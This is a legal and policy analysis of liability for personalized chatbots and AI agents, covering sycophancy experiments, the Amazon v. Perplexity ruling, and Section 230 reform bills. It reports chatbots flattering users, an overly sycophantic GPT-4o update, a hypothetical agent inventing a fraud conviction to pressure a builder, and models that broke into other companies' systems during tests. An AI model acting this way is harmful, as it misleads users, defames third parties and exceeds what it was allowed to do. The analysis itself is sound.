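### Experiments on memory and agreement

Researchers can test the plaintiffs' general claim that giving a chatbot information about a user makes it agree with that user more. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, and rewrote them as questions any student might ask, each ending in some version of "Was I wrong?"

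Five models answered these questions under different conditions, including with no history, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile and an instruction to personalize. The memory profile was a summary of the student that software had extracted from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
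|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize mattered more than the facts about the student. If they are right, this would help plaintiffs, because the provider writes that instruction and the user never sees it.

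Other results fit the complaints less well. Some models became more agreeable even when the history consisted of random conversations unrelated to the student. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. The families tend to describe a system that learned a person's weaknesses and exploited them. In this experiment, models flattered people more when they had a profile or a long history, but how accurately a model had inferred a student's personality made no significant difference.

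How well the model understood a student did matter for political explanations. On a four-point scale, students rated how closely a model's account of a policy matched their own views. Their conversation history made no significant difference on average. But for each extra point of accuracy, on a five-point scale, in the model's guess about a student's politics, the rating rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. These shifts are small, though they came from only two weeks of ordinary use.

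The study has clear limits as evidence in these lawsuits. It tested everyday quarrels, not delusions or suicidal thoughts, and its subjects were students with no particular vulnerability. It used its own memory system because the ones inside commercial products could not be tested. GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, was used only to label the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of three human raters 81.5 percent of the time.

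A later paper, *Recalling Too Well* (2026), supports the result on memory. It compared three memory systems with models that simply read the earlier chat, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems, meaning that answers moved further from the correct one. Much of the increase came from the step in which software extracts facts from the conversation. In many design-defect cases, the plaintiff must identify a safer design that the company could have used. An expert could cite this comparison as evidence of one, because models that read the earlier chat directly use the same conversation but mislead the user less.

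OpenAI's account is more cautious about memory. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The article explained what went wrong with a GPT-4o update released on April 25, 2025, which flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that training choices can make a model more sycophantic and that the company can reverse them. It is little evidence about Adam Raine's case, because he died two weeks before the update came out.

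### Experiments on persuasion

Sycophancy preserves or strengthens a person's existing beliefs, but researchers have also studied whether personal data helps a model change them. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would move toward its side were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponent 64.4 percent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

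That result combines the effect of personalization with the effect of debating a machine, because it compares a model that had personal data with people who did not. Without the data, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage over people, which suggests that the data helped but does not show how much.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), measured the effect of personalization more directly and with far more people. Nearly 77,000 participants talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Personalizing the arguments added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make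 them less accurate.

This is the best evidence that people overestimate how much personal data adds to persuasion, and OpenAI could fairly cite it against a claim that tailoring gives a chatbot unusual power over its users. But participants had one conversation about politics with a model trying to change their views, while Soelberg allegedly spent hundreds of hours with a model that confirmed his. A jury couldn't infer much about his case from a small effect in the experiment.

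### From an average effect to one person's case

In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50 percent. An experiment can sometimes be used to estimate that probability for one step in the causal argument. Suppose Jain and colleagues' estimates apply to everyone, and 100 people ask Gemini 2.5 Pro whether they were wrong. Thirty would get a sycophantic answer without a memory profile, and 75 would get one with a profile. At least 45 of those 75 would therefore have heard some criticism without the profile. For a person chosen at random from the 75, the probability that the profile caused the sycophantic answer is at least 45 ÷ 75, or 60 percent.

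The same calculation gives the opposite result for GPT 4.1 Mini, whose rate rises from 73 to 89. Of every 100 people, only 27 would have received criticism without a profile, so memory can account for at most 27 of the 89 sycophantic answers, or 30 percent. A user who blames memory for that model's flattery is probably wrong, because it would most likely have flattered him anyway. He might still have a claim that the model was defective from the start. For Claude Sonnet 4, memory accounts for at least 48 percent of the sycophantic answers, so the experiment doesn't establish whether memory was the probable cause of any one of them.

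These figures describe chatbots' answers and don't measure injuries. The plaintiff also has to show that the answers were a substantial factor in what the person did, and no researcher could ethically test that by exposing suicidal or delusional people to a flattering chatbot. Juries will have to rely on evidence about the individual, such as his messages, the order in which his symptoms appeared, what he told his family and what his doctors observed. Sewell's journal, in which he described how he felt when he was away from the Character, is evidence of this kind.

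An expert could take the user's messages from the conversation logs, run them through the same model with memory switched off, and see whether the answers change. Most injury cases don't allow such a test. Jain and colleagues did essentially this with their students' histories. The expert would need the exact version of the model and would have to generate each answer many times, because the software selects words partly at random. The method also becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, because a different answer might have led the user to send a different next message, and the expert can't know what that message would have been.

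Average effects are more directly useful to the nine states. Whether OpenAI misled parents about safety depends on how its products generally behave, which a controlled test on many conversations can help to show, and on what the company knew about that behavior. To use the results in court, the states will need tests of the models and memory features that OpenAI actually sold.

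## Agents that act for a user

A feed or a chatbot does harm through content that a person watches or reads, so a court can ask who supplied that content. An agent can also do harm through its actions, because it logs in to accounts, spends money and posts under its user's name. If an agent books a flight for the wrong week, the injury is the purchase itself, and there is no false content whose author a court could look for. Section 230 gives the developer little help in such a case, because a claim over a mistaken purchase doesn't treat anyone as a publisher.

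When an agent acts for a user, a court has to decide whose act it was, and the facts often point to more than one party. The user set the goal, the provider's model chose the steps, and the account was accessed with the user's password.

### Who could answer for an agent

The simplest rule makes the user responsible, as an employer is for an employee sent on an errand, because the user asked for the task and benefits from it. This rule would help third parties. A shop that receives an order, for example, would know whom to bill. The rule is harder on users, who can't see how a model plans and may never have imagined the step that caused the problem.

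Another rule places responsibility on the business that uses the software. Its best-known authority is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly indicated that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after they had traveled. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low, 2024). He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024).

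Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the ruling in that case as a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, which is fair. The chatbot in that case acted for the airline, whereas a shopping agent acts for the customer. If whoever uses a tool to deal with strangers is legally responsible for it, *Moffatt* could be used against the user as easily as against the company that built the agent.

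The developer might also be liable as the maker of a defective product, the theory the parents used in *Lemmon*. That theory would fit a case in which an agent orders the wrong medicine and makes someone ill. It fits the flight poorly because American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the traveler would have to rely on the developer's own terms of service.

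### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else under that person's control, and software can't agree to anything. The Restatement of Agency, a summary of the case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" because a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations. Wu concludes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) that if anyone holds authority delegated by the user, it is the software's provider. An Ohio bill described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) would deny AI systems legal personhood.

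This puts victims at a practical disadvantage. If a human assistant posts a libel on an employer's orders, the victim can sue both of them. If software posts it, the victim can't sue the software, and the user and the provider each have a reason to blame the other.

Electronic-transactions law also treats programs as tools rather than parties to a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which programs called "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because such a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

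Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a used bicycle for under $300 and it pays $900. If the agent were a human assistant, the user could argue that the assistant had no authority to spend that much, and would often win unless the user had given the seller reason to think otherwise. If the agent is software, the seller can reply that the order came from the user's own tool. That reply is strong if the seller had no way of knowing about the limit, so treating the agent as a tool may protect the user less than agency law would. The Uniform Act lets people escape some mistakes, but its special rule for individuals covers errors a person makes while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 with no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't fit the bicycle purchase, because the buyer's own program made the mistake.

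### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to consider whose act it is when an agent does something for a user was deciding a narrower question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it works in a loop:

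1. The browser, on the user's computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from the store. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook had objected, a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users.

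On August 4, 2026, a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, read "whoever" to mean a person, which ruled out the Assistant: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool". He concluded that the user, not Perplexity, gained access, because the browser on the user's machine communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only read screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant. He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed that the company gained access and had focused on permission.

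Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Smith also had reason to be cautious because the act is a criminal statute, and courts resolve ambiguities in such statutes against liability. If Perplexity were the intruder, its customers might be guilty of helping it.

EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called this conclusion right both legally and technically. The conclusion is modest, since Smith was reviewing a preliminary order and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation) for the Assistant's acts. He also left open the case of a developer with more control over its agent.

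The reasoning depends heavily on which computer sends the request. Wu points out that other agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, run on a virtual computer belonging to the provider. If two agents bought the same soap for the same customer, a court might decide that the user gained access when the agent ran on the user's computer, but that the provider did when it ran on the provider's. A company could then reduce its legal exposure by moving its software onto customers' laptops, without making the software any safer.

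### Paper towels and errands

Amazon asked a larger panel to rehear the case, and its best argument was about vague instructions. A user may ask only to "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that this user never chose to visit the store and that Perplexity made all the decisions.

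The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

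Wu proposes a test based on whose purposes the agent was serving, which is better than one based on where the software is located. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's right to enter a site, unless the website shows that the provider used the visit for its own ends. An advantage of this test is that it takes personalization into account. If the agent picks Amazon because its memory shows that the customer always buys towels there, the choice is close to being the customer's own, but if it picks a store because that store pays Perplexity a commission, Perplexity is using the customer's password for its own ends. The test works less well for harm to outsiders, because an agent can use wrongful means to serve its user faithfully.

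Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service, and Amazon has since relied on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Meta's agent Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Each company would like to do the personalizing itself, and Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

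Those terms bind customers, so the user again risks liability. In comments appended to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Goldman asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could now sue them. Amazon probably won't want to sue. Wu found nothing in the record suggesting that Amazon had closed even one customer's account for using the Assistant.

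### California's bar on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing as a defense that the AI acted autonomously. Because the law includes those who "used" the system, the bar applies to an agent's user as well as its maker.

The law removes a defense but creates no new liability. A plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim. Under the California Civil Code, the defendant may still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may argue that others were at fault. Legislators added language to clarify this in September 2025, after the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill.

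The statute will probably have a modest effect. California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and Air Canada lost with an argument similar to the barred defense in a place that had no such statute. A developer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but can still argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is an argument about foreseeability. Judges will have to separate the two arguments, and the same engineer's testimony may support both.

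The law also cannot supply a state of mind that no one had. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discussed incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests. No outside customer could be called the user, but lawyers still doubted that either company had violated the hacking law, because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

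### An agent posts a false review

Suppose Dana now has an agent that can post online, and its memory contains her old complaints about Doe, the builder. Doe didn't keep her deposit and has no criminal record. The agent posts a false review under Dana's name, and Doe sues the review site and the agent's developer for defamation. The outcome depends largely on what Dana asked the agent to do.

| Dana's instruction | What the agent posts | Who provided the false part | Developer's likely status |
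|---|---|---|---|
| "Post this: Doe kept my deposit." | "Doe kept my deposit." | Dana | Host |
| "Say he kept my deposit, and make it persuasive." | "Doe kept my deposit, and he did the same to my neighbors." | Dana for her deposit, the developer for the neighbors | Host for the first claim, speaker for the second |
| "Review everyone I hired this year." | "Doe was convicted of fraud." | The developer, perhaps with Dana | Speaker |
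| "Get some money out of Doe." | "Doe was convicted of fraud", as a way to put pressure on him | The developer, perhaps with Dana | Speaker |

The review site should be immune in every row, because it published a review that came from someone else, whether Dana or the developer. The company that built and runs the agent can be an information content provider, so Doe's objection that a program made up the conviction, and that a program can't be a provider, should fail. The site would lose its immunity only if it contributed something itself, for example by running the agent or by rewriting the review into something worse.

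The developer's position gets weaker as Dana's instructions get vaguer. When she dictates the lie, the agent does little more than a keyboard. When she asks for persuasion, she still supplies one accusation, but the model adds neighbors she never mentioned. In the last two rows she supplies no accusation, and her grudges don't make her the source of the conviction claim, just as they didn't in the chatbot's answer. The developer could cite *Amazon v. Perplexity* to argue that the user is the one who posts. But the issue there was who entered a computer under the hacking law, and Smith named one party. Section 230 concerns who created the words, and two parties can do that together. So even if Dana is the one who posted the review, the developer can be the source of the lie in it.

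Dana may have her own defense, since Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held a woman immune for reposting someone else's article. Dana could similarly argue that the information about the conviction came from another provider, the developer. That would be a fair argument if she asked only for reviews and never saw the text. But she commissioned the review and it went out under her name, so a court might well find that she helped to create it.

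A developer can reduce the danger by making the agent show Dana the draft before it posts. If she reads "convicted of fraud", knows she has never heard of a conviction and approves the post anyway, Doe has good evidence that she was careless. But the model invented the conviction, and Dana's approval doesn't make her the source of that claim, so it would help the developer dispute fault much more than claim immunity.

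Even if Dana never saw the draft, California doesn't let her or the developer argue that the agent acted alone, but each can still blame the other. Dana can say that she asked for honest reviews, and the developer can say that she spent months telling its product that Doe was a crook. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* points out that records of what an agent did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the provider's systems. For the last row, Doe would want the record of the agent's steps as well as the text of the review. "Get some money out of Doe" could have led to a polite letter, and the record may show whether anything Dana said led the agent to choose a public accusation instead.

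## Bills that would redraw the line

Judges have had to apply Section 230, a 1996 statute, to feeds, chatbots and agents. Some bills in Congress would remove its protection from companies that use personal data to rank posts. Others would exclude generative AI from it, define AI systems as products, or repeal the section entirely. None had become law by early December 2026. States have moved faster on chatbots, mostly by imposing specific duties on the companies that run them. Congress is considering whether to override some state AI laws.

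### Personalization as the trigger

Three bills aimed at recommender systems give personal data different weight.

| | Dangerous Algorithms bill (March 2021) | Malicious Algorithms bill (October 2021) | Algorithm Accountability bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking covered | Any automated ranking that isn't obvious to users | Ranking that uses information about an individual | Ranking based on the user's personal data |
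| Claims affected | Terrorism and civil rights conspiracies | Any claim over physical or severe emotional injury | A new claim for bodily injury or death |
| Search results | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, but only the initial results |
| Newest-first lists | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt |
| Size exemption | 10 million or fewer monthly users | 5 million or fewer monthly users | Fewer than 1 million registered users |

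The *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) would cover any ranking by "an algorithm, model, or other computational process" unless the order was "obvious, understandable, and transparent" to a reasonable user. The bill does not mention personal data. A list sorted by views would be exempt, but a feed sorted by a secret formula would be covered even if every user saw the same feed. A court would therefore not have to decide whether Facebook's 2009 system was tailored, which Nelson and Berzon disagreed about.

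The bill would make the company an information content provider for the few claims the bill covers. Techdirt's *Another Section 230 Reform Bill* objected that this treats platforms as the speakers of posts their users wrote, and reported that the sponsor's office presented the bill as a way to reverse *Force v. Facebook*. Reversing *Force* would now help terrorism victims less than it might have before *Taamneh*, because they would still have to prove that a platform culpably took part in an attack.

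Under the *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*, a company would lose its immunity if it made a personalized recommendation that "materially contributed" to an injury, and either knew or should have known it was making the recommendation or made it recklessly. The bill defines a personalized recommendation as the use of a "personalized algorithm", one "that relies on information specific to an individual", to make an item materially more prominent than others.

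That phrase resembles the test in *Roommates.com*, but Kozinski asked whether a site had contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under the bill, a court would ask whether the recommendation contributed to someone's injury, which is much easier to show. A platform that recommended a libel to the victim's neighbors could lose its immunity if the victim suffered severe emotional injury. Lindley's warning that platforms would become liable for the libels they rank would then be well founded.

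The National Law Review pointed out that the company apparently would need to know only that it was personalizing content, not that the content was false or harmful. Every company with a personalized feed knows that it is personalizing. The definition is also broad. A feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, relies on information specific to that user, and the bill has no exception for chronological order.

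The *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, covers automated systems that "rank, order, promote, recommend, amplify, or similarly curate content" using the user's personal data, including preferences and behavior. It exempts chronological lists and searches, but the search exemption ends once the user moves past the initial results. If a boy searches for subway surfing, for example, the bill exempts the first page of clips but covers the personalized clips that follow. It also exempts email, direct messaging, shopping and review sites, music and podcast services, and news and sports sites.

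The senators introduced the bill two months after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, as part of an effort against political violence, KJZZ (2025) reported. It would remove a defense and also create a new federal claim. Platforms would have to take reasonable care in designing and running these systems to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death that a system's design or performance helps cause. The victim could be a user or someone a user attacked, so the families in both the Nazario and Buffalo cases could try to sue under it. Sen. Kelly's office's *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) compares this duty to a manufacturer's responsibility for a product's design.

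The drafting has two problems. Section 230 would stop applying to a company that "violates" the duty, so a court would have to decide whether the company was careless before it knew whether the company was immune. McKeown made a similar complaint about *Roommates.com*. The text also doesn't limit the loss of immunity to the claim at issue. Read literally, it would deny a platform that broke the duty once any immunity against an unrelated libel suit. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Algorithm Accountability Act*, limits the loss to "those claims". The senators probably meant that, but the text should include the limit.

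### Generation as the trigger

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (*S. 1993*) in 2023. It would remove a service's immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service, whether or not the output is personalized. Only subsection (c)(2)(A), on good-faith moderation, would still apply.

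If Section 230 already doesn't protect a chatbot's own statements, as Cox and Wyden believe, the bill would change little for an invented conviction. It would matter more for accurate summaries of other people's posts, which a court might otherwise treat as hosting. It would also affect services that write nothing, because it defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating" new text or images, whether or not it did so in the case at hand. If a platform used a language model to rank videos, a plaintiff could argue that the ranking involved generative AI. A plaintiff could make the same argument about moderation, so X would have had to defend *Ryan* under the narrower (c)(2)(A). A better draft would remove immunity only for content the system generated.

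The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that the bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts". That prediction looks poor, because generative AI has grown enormously even though no court appears to have given a chatbot provider Section 230 immunity. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late 2023, TechFreedom organized a letter against it. The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and Americans for Prosperity, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). Given the bill's wording, their concern about content moderation is better founded than R Street's prediction.

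### AI as a product

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would settle by statute the question that divided Conway and her critics. An AI system would be a product, and a person it harmed could sue the developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- careless design, normally with proof that a reasonable alternative design existed;
- failure to warn of a foreseeable risk;
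- breach of an express promise about the product;
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, for which the developer would be strictly liable.

Several provisions apply directly to the chatbot suits. The definition of "design" includes training data, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company would have difficulty arguing that sycophancy is not part of a chatbot's design. Strict liability would extend to foreseeable misuse, which would weaken OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive a user's rights. The definition of harm includes emotional distress and reputational injury, so Doe could sue as well.

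The bill's definition of an AI system covers software that can make or help make "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" by statistical or other computational methods. A spreadsheet that forecasts a shop's sales would arguably qualify. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also raised concerns about fairness and due process because the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law.

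The bill could also make some users liable. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. Deployers would usually escape liability unless they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer. If Dana's agent came from a startup that has since gone bankrupt, a literal reading of the bill would let Doe sue Dana over the agent's design, even though Dana had no part in it. The senators presumably had businesses in mind and could fix this by excluding consumers.

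The bill does not mention Section 230, which applies to both federal and state civil claims, so a feed's owner could still argue that a product liability claim treats it as the publisher of other people's posts. Classifying the software as a product would not resolve the disagreement between *Lemmon* and *Dyroff*.

### Repeal

Bill text from Senator Blackburn's office would repeal Section 230 under the title "Sunset Section 230 Act" and create a duty of care for chatbot developers. Senator Lindsey Graham offered an earlier repeal bill in 2021, and Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* has a separate category for repeal bills.

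Without Section 230, courts would return to defamation law's categories of publisher and distributor. They would have to decide whether a feed is more like CompuServe, which a court compared to a newsstand, or Prodigy, which moderated its boards. A plaintiff could cite personalization as evidence of editorial control. Repeal would also end the separate protection for removing posts, so moderating could again expose a service to liability, the problem Congress set out to fix in 1996.

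### Three outputs under each bill

Suppose a large platform's feed shows a subway-surfing clip to a 15-year-old, who is hurt copying it. Separately, a chatbot with memory falsely tells Dana that Doe was convicted of fraud, and an agent posts the same false claim as a review under Dana's name.

| Bill | Ranked feed | Chatbot answer using memory | Agent's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Algorithms | No change | No change | No change |
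| Malicious Algorithms | Immunity ends if the recommendation materially contributed to the injury | Probably no change | Probably no change |
| Algorithm Accountability | New claim, with no immunity if the platform was careless | No change | No change |
| S. 1993 | Immunity ends only if generative AI was involved | No immunity | No immunity for the developer |
| AI LEAD | New product claim, but Section 230 may still bar it | New product claim | New product claim against the developer |
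| Repeal | No immunity | No immunity | No immunity for the developer or the review site |

The Dangerous Algorithms bill would not affect these claims because none of them concerns terrorism or a civil rights conspiracy. The two bills that depend on personal data would not help Doe, even though the chatbot's answer may be the most personalized item in the table. Their sponsors were thinking of software that ranks other people's posts, and a model that invents a conviction is not ranking posts. A chatbot that used Dana's history to choose which forum posts to show her would be a closer case.

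Only repeal would clearly expose the review site to liability. Under S. 1993, Doe could also try to sue the site if it had screened the review with a generative model that missed the lie.

### Lawful speech and small services

The EFF opposed the Malicious Algorithms bill because it would harm users' free expression and entrench the largest companies. It argued that personalized recommendations are not the problem and that lawmakers should instead pass a strong privacy law and restore competition.

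The worry that these bills would limit expression comes from the cost of lawsuits. Suppose a platform earns $2 for every thousand times it recommends videos about recovering from an eating disorder, and one recommendation in 10 million leads to a suit that costs $50,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is $5 per thousand recommendations, so the platform loses money by recommending these videos even if it wins every case and most viewers benefit from them.

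Supporters of the Algorithm Accountability Act can reply that the company could leave the videos up for people who search for them or follow their makers. The bill also requires only reasonable care, so a court could weigh the videos' benefits. This is a fair reply to the concern about removal, though videos that aren't recommended may have almost no audience. Supporters of repeal can't make the same reply, because repeal could expose the company to lawsuits for hosting the videos too.

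The bills protect small services unevenly. The 2021 bills counted monthly users and exempted any service that stayed at or under the limit in at least three of the previous twelve months, so a seasonal site could exceed it for the rest of the year and remain exempt. The 2025 bill counts registered users, so a twenty-year-old commercial forum with 1.2 million accounts would be covered even if only 30,000 people still used it. S. 1993 and the AI LEAD Act have no size exemption, and repeal would affect every blog with a comment section.

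The 2025 bill would also make it harder for the platforms it covers to get a weak case dismissed early, because a judge usually needs evidence to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

### Constitutional limits

Congress created the immunity and can generally withdraw it. A platform that lost it could still raise a First Amendment defense to each claim. A new duty is easier to challenge, because it could make a company liable for recommending lawful speech.

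Platforms would cite *Moody* and argue that their feeds are expression. The Algorithm Accountability Act's focus on personal data may help its defenders, since Kagan left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Davila relied on that open question when he refused to block California's similarly worded limits on addictive feeds. But the bill would also cover feeds that combine personal data with a company's own standards, and platforms have a stronger claim to protection for those.

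The bill's First Amendment clause is nearly useless. It states that nothing in the duty authorizes "the Commission" to enforce that duty on the basis of viewpoint. But the bill gives enforcement to injured people, not to any commission, and the clause does not limit what they can argue. A plaintiff could still claim that a platform was careless to recommend an angry political speech to an angry man.

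The AI LEAD Act has a constitutional problem of its own. Its strict liability for reputational injury would let Doe win damages without proving that anyone was careless, but the First Amendment usually requires at least negligence in a defamation case. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a public figure can't avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead of libel. Judges would probably apply the same logic to a product claim over a false statement. Claims over physical injuries would be constitutionally safer, especially if they concerned something other than the ideas in an answer.

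### Status in December 2026

The two 2021 bills died with the 117th Congress. Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021 (H.R. 5596)* gives the date as January 3, 2023. LegiScan's *US SB1993* lists the generative AI bill as dead too.

The 2025 bills are still pending but have barely moved. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the Senate version of the Algorithm Accountability Act as introduced. PolicySoup's *Algorithm Accountability Act* shows the House version in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The AI LEAD Act gained two more cosponsors in March, Senators Peter Welch and Angus King, but PolicyRisk recorded no votes on it. Durbin is retiring, and both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it acts first.

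The annual defense policy bill offers a last chance to pass these bills. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in mid-November that senators hoped to use it for online safety measures, but this is not evidence that any of these particular bills will be included.

### State duties for chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties on companies without defining who counts as the speaker of a chatbot's output. It covers "companion chatbots", which give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

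An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

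These duties largely avoid Section 230 because they concern the operator's own warnings and precautions. They also give a plaintiff a definite standard. The parties in *Garcia* argued over whether a company had any duty to a user who died by suicide, whereas a California plaintiff can point to a missing protocol. The law calls for crisis referrals, which ChatGPT had already given Adam Raine, but it does not regulate sycophancy or prevent a chatbot from using what it remembers.

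New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines them partly by whether they keep information from earlier sessions to personalize the relationship. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Personalization therefore helps determine whether the law applies, but it doesn't make the company liable for whatever the system writes.

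### Federal preemption

Congress can override such laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The technology industry wants one national standard, and its trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the savings estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is weak evidence about the cost of any particular state law.

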